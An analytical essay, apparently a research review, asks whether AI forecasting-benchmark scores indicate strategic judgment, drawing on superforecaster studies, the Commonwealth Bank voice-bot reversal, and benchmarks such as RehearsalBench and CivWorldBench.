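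This miss alone would prove little, because events with a 5% chance sometimes happen. But Todd gave AI only a 7% chance of solving a Millennium Problem by the end of 2027, and more than 1,000 AI researchers surveyed in December 2024 had a median date of about 2054. Experts on the institute's panel were closer, with a median of 60% by 2040, though their question also counted solutions found with substantial help from AI. In Metaculus' *When will AI solve a Millennium Problem* (2024), 17 forecasters had a median date of December 2035. That question requires the AI to work independently and a peer-reviewed journal to publish the proof, so the events of 2026 do not automatically settle it.

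These misses are also closely linked, because faster progress in AI raised test scores, company revenue and mathematical ability together. A long list of forecasts that were too low may therefore amount to only a few independent mistakes, and it doesn't show that forecasters will underestimate the next two years as well. But a strong record on other subjects did not prevent these errors. The superforecasters on the institute's panel had earned their reputations in geopolitical tournaments, as the Forecasting Research Institute's *A Professional Superforecaster Walks Us Through His AI Progress Forecasts* explains.

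Forecasters did better on some of AI's wider effects. Most expected no large change in GDP or employment by now, and Todd agrees there has been none. But people who predicted the technology well have often done worse on politics. *Forecasting alpha is running out* (Nardo, 2026) reviews *What 2026 Looks Like*, a scenario Daniel Kokotajlo wrote in 2021, and finds that its technical forecasts mostly held up but its political and cultural ones mostly did not. Nardo expects politics and economics to matter more to the future of AI from now on, and extrapolating trends works much less well in those areas.

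## Whether forecasting skill stands in for strategic judgment

In July 2025, the Commonwealth Bank of Australia announced a plan to replace 45 customer-service jobs with an AI voice bot. Its staff union soon reported that calls were increasing, and in August the bank dropped the plan and admitted that it still needed people in those jobs. *RehearsalBench* (Siddiqui and Perera, 2026) uses the case to show that managers have to anticipate the effects of a change before they make it.

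Strategic judgment is the ability to choose a course of action and carry it through when the results are uncertain and other people will respond. It includes noticing which questions matter, finding options, predicting their results, weighing aims, acting against opponents who respond, and changing course. A forecasting test measures prediction and either supplies most of the other parts to the forecaster or leaves them out.

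### The bank's decision, part by part

A tournament organizer could have asked whether the bank would receive more calls in August than in June, but only after noticing that call volume might be a problem. Forecasters would have received the question, the deadline and the settlement rules ready-made. According to Good Judgment, ForecastBench doesn't capture the work of formulating the right questions.

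Forecasters also don't have to come up with options, which can matter more than an accurate probability. Suppose, with invented figures, that replacing the staff would save the bank $4 million if the bot coped and cost it $10 million if it didn't. If the bot has a 75% chance of coping, replacing them is worth 0.75 × 4 − 0.25 × 10, or $0.5 million on average. A forecaster who said 70% would value it at −$0.2 million and advise against it, so the five-point error would cost the bank $0.5 million on average.

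Suppose a manager thinks of running a trial first, which costs $0.5 million and shows whether the bot can handle the work before anyone loses a job. The bank would go ahead only if the trial succeeded, so its average gain would be 0.75 × $4 million − $0.5 million, or $2.5 million. Thinking of the trial adds four times as much value as correcting the forecast, and the trial is the best choice at either probability.

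Whether $10 million is the right price to put on failure depends on how much the bank cares about long waits, its reputation and the people who would lose their jobs. In a tournament, the scoring rule sets the penalty for errors in advance. In *The Psychology of Intelligence Analysis*, Mellers, Stone and colleagues (2015) point out that the Brier score treats errors in both directions alike, whereas intelligence analysts are more likely to report a threat when missing one would do serious harm.

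A good forecaster would have tried to predict the union's response, so forecasting tests give some practice in anticipating opponents. But the union would not have reacted to a submitted forecast. The bank could have negotiated before the announcement, and would then have had to deal with the union's next move.

The bank changed course within about a month. Tournaments for people test a small part of the ability to change course, because forecasters can update their probabilities as news arrives, but most tests of bots accept only one forecast per question. Updating a probability is also much easier than publicly reversing a decision.

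### Accuracy and ability in people

One argument for using forecasting as a proxy for strategic judgment is that every option's value depends on a prediction. Someone who gave the bot a 10% chance of coping would have rejected even the trial. Forecasts are also easier to score than decisions, because the bank will never learn what would have happened if it had kept its original plan. As Harford argues, a plausible justification doesn't test skill the way an outcome does.

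There is also evidence that accurate forecasters tend to reason well. Mellers and colleagues studied 743 people who had made at least 30 forecasts over two years of the IARPA tournament, which had 199 questions. They had tested participants beforehand and randomly assigned some to teams or to probability training. In this table, a positive correlation means that people with more of the trait or habit forecast more accurately.

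| Trait, condition or habit | Correlation with accuracy |
|---|---|
| Finding patterns (Raven's matrices, a standard reasoning test) | 0.23 |
| Resisting an obvious but wrong answer | 0.15 |
| Political knowledge, tested twice | 0.18 and 0.20 |
| Actively open-minded thinking | 0.10 |
| Training in probability | 0.17 |
| Working in a team | 0.30 |
| Time spent before forecasting | 0.30 |
| Updating forecasts often | 0.49 |

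Differences in accuracy also persisted. The 100 best and 100 worst forecasters on the first 25 questions stayed about half a standard deviation apart on the remaining questions.

The links to reasoning are real but weak. The pattern test's correlation with accuracy is 0.23, which means it accounts for about 5% of the variation in accuracy. Intelligence, political knowledge and open-mindedness together account for about 10%. The forecasters scored well above average on the tests, which tends to shrink correlations, so the links might be stronger among people in general. The pattern test's correlation with accuracy also fell with practice, from 0.22 on the first 50 questions to 0.10 on the last 50.

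The figure for updating is high partly because people who updated often were, on average, forecasting with more recent news. When Mellers and colleagues counted only first forecasts, the link with updating disappeared. *Identifying and cultivating superforecasters as a method of improving probabilistic predictions* (Mellers 2015) attributes the superforecasters' success to motivation and good working conditions as well as ability.

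People's written explanations offer more direct evidence about their reasoning. *Measuring Judgment Quality in Natural-Language Explanations* (2026) compares patterns in the explanations with the accuracy of 55,463 forecasts. Of the 23 patterns with a clear link to accuracy, the researchers had correctly predicted the direction of 21. One exception came when they compared forecasters instead of single forecasts. They had expected people who "wallowed in uncertainty" to be less accurate, but those people were slightly more accurate.

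None of this shows that good forecasters also make better decisions. Mellers and colleagues did not test their participants' decisions, though they cite research linking intelligence to competent decision making. Two skills can each be linked to intelligence without being closely linked to each other. If decision skill correlated at 0.5 with the pattern test, and intelligence were the only connection between forecasting and decision skill, the two skills would correlate at about 0.12. With other connections, the correlation could be anywhere from −0.73 to 0.96.

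### When the better forecaster is the worse guide

A weather forecast's accuracy can diverge from its usefulness. In *Forecast Skill Is Not Decision Skill*, Raeth and Ludwig (2025) compared a machine-learning model with a conventional weather model on several weather-dependent decisions. The ranking of the two models sometimes changed even between similar decisions, and some differences between them appeared only when the researchers looked at decisions.

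For example, a council might treat its roads whenever the chance of ice exceeds 5%. One forecaster says 2% on nights when the true chance is 8%. The error adds only 0.0036 to the expected Brier score, but the council wrongly leaves the roads untreated. Another forecaster says 65% when the true chance is 80%. That error adds 0.0225, about six times as much, yet the council correctly treats the roads.

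A more serious problem arises when a forecaster has learned from other people's decisions. *Testing World Models on Actions They Have Never Seen* (2026) covers 25 versions of retail forecasting models in simulated markets. Overall, the versions that were better at forecasting the results of merchants' existing plans were also better at forecasting the results of new plans, with correlations between 0.32 and 0.66. But among versions of one model, the correlation was negative when merchants planned around expected demand, reaching −0.35 in one market and −0.69 in another.

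If shops always cut prices just before a busy holiday, a model can learn that price cuts go with high sales. It will forecast holiday sales well but overestimate what a price cut would do in a quiet week. The model versions that learned most from the merchants' plans made the best forecasts and also learned this kind of mistake most thoroughly. These were not language models, but language models also learn from records of decisions that people made for a reason.

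### Where an AI's accuracy comes from

AI systems may forecast well for different reasons than people do. *The role of actively open-minded thinking* (2013) reports that open-minded people forecast better because they collect more information. A bot collects information because its scaffold includes instructions to do so, so thorough research is weak evidence that the model is open-minded.

de Neufville has come to think that subjective judgment matters less in forecasting than he once believed. People often rely on it because a full analysis would take too long, he argues, while an AI is fast enough to base almost every part of a forecast on historical frequencies and detailed analysis. If he is right, an AI can match a superforecaster's accuracy while using less of the judgment that made the superforecaster impressive.

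*Evaluating Strategic Reasoning in Forecasting Agents* (Liptay, Schwarz and colleagues at FutureSearch, 2026) tried to separate research from judgment in a backtest with 1,417 questions and a frozen collection of web pages. When each model did its own research, Claude Opus 4.6 had the best Brier score, 0.131, and Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 0.143. When the models all worked from the same prepared summaries, Gemini scored 0.141 and Opus 0.153. Opus's lead therefore seems to have come from finding better evidence.

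Deciding what to look for can require strategic judgment. For example, one backtest question was whether Brazil's lower house would pass a long-delayed recycling bill by the end of 2025. Opus made 17 searches, mostly about bill numbers and procedure, and gave the bill a 30% chance. It did not look into why the government might want the bill passed just then. Brazil was about to host the COP30 climate summit, and the house approved the bill 12 days before the summit opened. FutureSearch's best bot had given weight to the summit and gave the bill a 70% chance.

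Another question was whether Nigeria's university lecturers would call a new strike lasting at least a week. Opus estimated the chance at 72%, after reading that the union's president had said the next strike would be total, with "no going back". It had also read that the union would meet again before deciding, but left this out of its final reasoning. FutureSearch's best bot estimated 30%, partly because the two sides had already made progress on most of the union's demands. The union suspended its current strike and later signed an agreement with the government.

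Human experts reviewed 130 of Opus's worst forecasts and found significant errors of strategic reasoning in 24. To guard against hindsight, the researchers included questions on which their best bot had done much better than Opus, and counted an error only if Opus repeated it in a second run.

Errors of this kind worsen an average forecasting score only slightly. In both examples, Opus's Brier score was about 0.4 worse than that of FutureSearch's best bot. If all 24 errors made that much difference, correcting them would improve Opus's average by about 0.007. Averaging four forecasts, two from Opus and one each from Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.4, improved on Opus alone by 0.005 without making any of the models better at reading a politician's motives. A small lead on a leaderboard could therefore come from correcting such errors or from averaging forecasts.

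A model trained to forecast can also earn rewards for correct answers without learning to reason properly, as Lee, Yang and colleagues (2025) warn in *Advancing Event Forecasting through Massive Training of Large Language Models*. When a question has only two possible answers, the model will often be right by luck, and the reward then reinforces whatever reasoning it used.

### Right answers and valid reasons

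Liptay and colleagues did not check whether Opus's forecasts were right for the wrong reasons. In *WorldReasoner*, Chi, Chamoun and colleagues (2026) tested something close to this in a backtest drawn from 345 settled questions. After each event, an AI agent worked out which earlier events had led to the outcome and ranked their importance. The researchers then counted how many of the top five events appeared in a model's own diagram of causes, allowing a date error of up to seven days.

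| Setting | Top-five events found, correct forecasts | Top-five events found, wrong forecasts |
|---|---|---|
| Diagram of causes, no search | 5.1% | 4.7% |
| Diagram of causes, with search | 10.8% | 8.0% |

Without search, models found about one important event for every four questions, whether their forecasts were right or wrong. With search, they found somewhat more when their forecasts were right. The sources they cited were also more relevant in correct forecasts, where 62.6% were among those the agent later used to explain the outcome, compared with 48.0% in wrong ones.

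The small gaps are weaker evidence of bad reasoning than they appear. A perfect reasoner who gives 60% to each of 100 uncertain events will be wrong about 40 times, though the reasoning behind those 40 forecasts may be as good as the reasoning behind the other 60. Many of the important events probably happened after the models had to make their forecasts. The list of events is also unreliable, since human reviewers accepted only 68% of the 492 they examined and rejected 23% for errors such as wrong dates or sources that didn't support them.

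Averages over many questions are more informative. Across the six models in the search setting, accuracy correlated at about 0.6 with the share of important events each model found. That fits the idea that better forecasters understand events better, but six models are too few to establish it, and each was scored on a different selection of questions.

Models with search were right 68.8% of the time, compared with 64.4% for those that also had to explain their forecasts by drawing a diagram of causes. Chi and colleagues suggest that models can identify relevant causes but struggle to turn them into a probability.

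### Forecasting and general ability

Forecasting accuracy also rises with general ability, so a good score may add little to what other tests already show. In 2024, Karger and colleagues compared models' Brier scores with their ratings on Chatbot Arena, a site where people vote for the better of two answers. The correlation was −0.68, so models with higher ratings forecast more accurately. Brier scores had a similar correlation, −0.67, with the computing power used in training. Among the 30 models tested on Freeciv, the correlation between forecasting and a general ability index was weaker, at 0.48.

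Forecasting seems to require some distinct skill. In *System1-Arena* (2026), it was the hardest of 13 subjects for 25 of 29 models, and some fast models that did well at classification did much worse at forecasting. But even a perfect forecaster would get many uncertain events wrong, so low accuracy alone doesn't show that models are worse at forecasting than at other tasks.

*CivWorldBench* (Li, Yu et al., 2026) used the strategy game Freeciv to test eleven models on three skills: making ordinary forecasts, working out hidden facts such as how aggressive a civilization is, and predicting the effects of a change. A combined score tracked real-world forecasting leaderboards more closely than a general ability index. This is some evidence that forecasting is linked to a wider understanding of how events unfold. But models that were good at ordinary forecasts were not consistently good at the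 other two skills.

Predicting the size of an effect was especially difficult. Nine of the eleven models scored below −0.3 on a scale where predicting no effect earns zero. They changed their forecasts about as much after a trivial edit to the game as after an important one. Li, Yu and colleagues also had models advise the game's players, and found that ordinary forecasting scores alone were not enough to identify the useful advisers.

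### Models scored on forecasts and decisions

RehearsalBench offers the most direct comparison of forecasting and strategic judgment. Siddiqui and Perera built a simulator from a real bank's call records and used it to create 14 fictional banks. Ten language models read management reports and chose a plan for each bank, which could change staffing or opening hours or add an AI voice agent. Every model then forecast the effects of the same list of changes. The simulator could replay the same calls under each plan, so the researchers knew what the alternatives would have produced.

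The best models found plans that beat a limited computer search in up to half of their runs, and their forecasts were far better than assuming nothing would change. But Siddiqui and Perera report that planning and forecasting skill "do not always coincide". On average, every model got the direction of each effect right but overstated the size of several. They predicted about five times as many extra repeat calls from an AI voice agent as the simulator produced, an error that might lead a manager to reject a useful system.

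Some of these errors may come from the simulator, because its call records date from 1999 and its effects of AI are partly assumed. The researchers therefore also asked the models to forecast the results of 33 real organizational changes. The models ranked much as they had in the simulator, which supports the forecasting half of the test. Nobody could check the decisions this way, because each organization tried only one option.

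Other experiments suggest that using a forecast well is a separate skill. In *Forecast Workflow Bench* (2026), models could buy forecasts from specialized statistical tools before making a decision. None of the models that the researchers ran on their own machines benefited significantly from the tools, and two did significantly worse with them. OpenAI's Astra bought forecasts it barely needed. When instructed to count their cost, it cut its spending by 98.5%, and the losses from its decisions rose by only 1.6%, though this comparison covered just 16 cases.

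*Training Language Models To Be Coherent Decision-Makers* (2026) separates the two skills more cleanly. The researchers first asked small models for a probability, then changed the stakes and the wording while keeping the evidence fixed. Extra training made the models' choices more consistent with their probabilities and the stakes, even in subjects they had not trained on. So a model can learn to use its probabilities better without making them more accurate.

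### What experts thought a win would mean

In the fifth wave of LEAP, the Forecasting Research Institute's survey of February 2026, participants disagreed about what it would mean if AI beat the superforecasters on ForecastBench. Many wrote that AI does well on subjects with plenty of data, such as weather, sport and finance, but struggles with geopolitics, where data are sparse and context matters more. Others raised the familiar objections that the human score is fixed and that AI gets repeated attempts.

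One superforecaster wrote that the score measures how well a language model predicts "in general" and was not meant to compare it specifically with superforecasters. Another thought that winning would be much harder than becoming competitive, because it would require knowing when not to be confident and handling many unusual types of question.

Good Judgment complained that the institute's blog post left out most of this. The post called superforecasters the "most bullish" group because their median date was the earliest. Good Judgment replied that many of them expected an early win partly because they thought the test favored AI.

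The complaint is partly fair. The post mentioned that people debated the significance of the milestone, and "bullish" was a reasonable description of the dates. But it omitted that some superforecasters expected an early win for reasons unrelated to forecasting ability. Good Judgment quotes a few participants but does not say how many held this view.

### A study that could settle the question

To find out whether forecasting skill stands in for strategic judgment, researchers would need to score the same systems on forecasts and on decisions whose results they know. They would also need to hold general ability constant, because a more capable model will probably do better at both. Statisticians can do this with a partial correlation:

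(r₁ − r₂r₃) / √((1 − r₂²)(1 − r₃²)),

where r₁ is the correlation between forecasting and decisions, r₂ the correlation between forecasting and general ability, and r₃ the correlation between decisions and general ability. If these were 0.6, 0.68 and 0.7, the partial correlation would be only 0.24. Most of the apparent link between forecasting and decisions would have come from general ability.

A study would need about 140 independent systems to have an 80% chance of detecting a partial correlation of 0.24. With ten models, as in RehearsalBench, only a partial correlation above about 0.67 would be statistically significant. Finding 140 independent systems would be hard because most bots depend on the same few models.

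An experiment with a single model would be more practical. Mantic has already retrained gpt-oss-120b to forecast better. Researchers could check that the original and retrained versions have similar general ability, give them the same decisions in a simulator, and see which chooses better plans. The tasks should require the models to find their own options and respond to opponents, because choosing from a fixed list would mostly test prediction again. If the retrained version chose no better than the original, a high forecasting score would be poor evidence of strategic judgment, at least for models trained this way.
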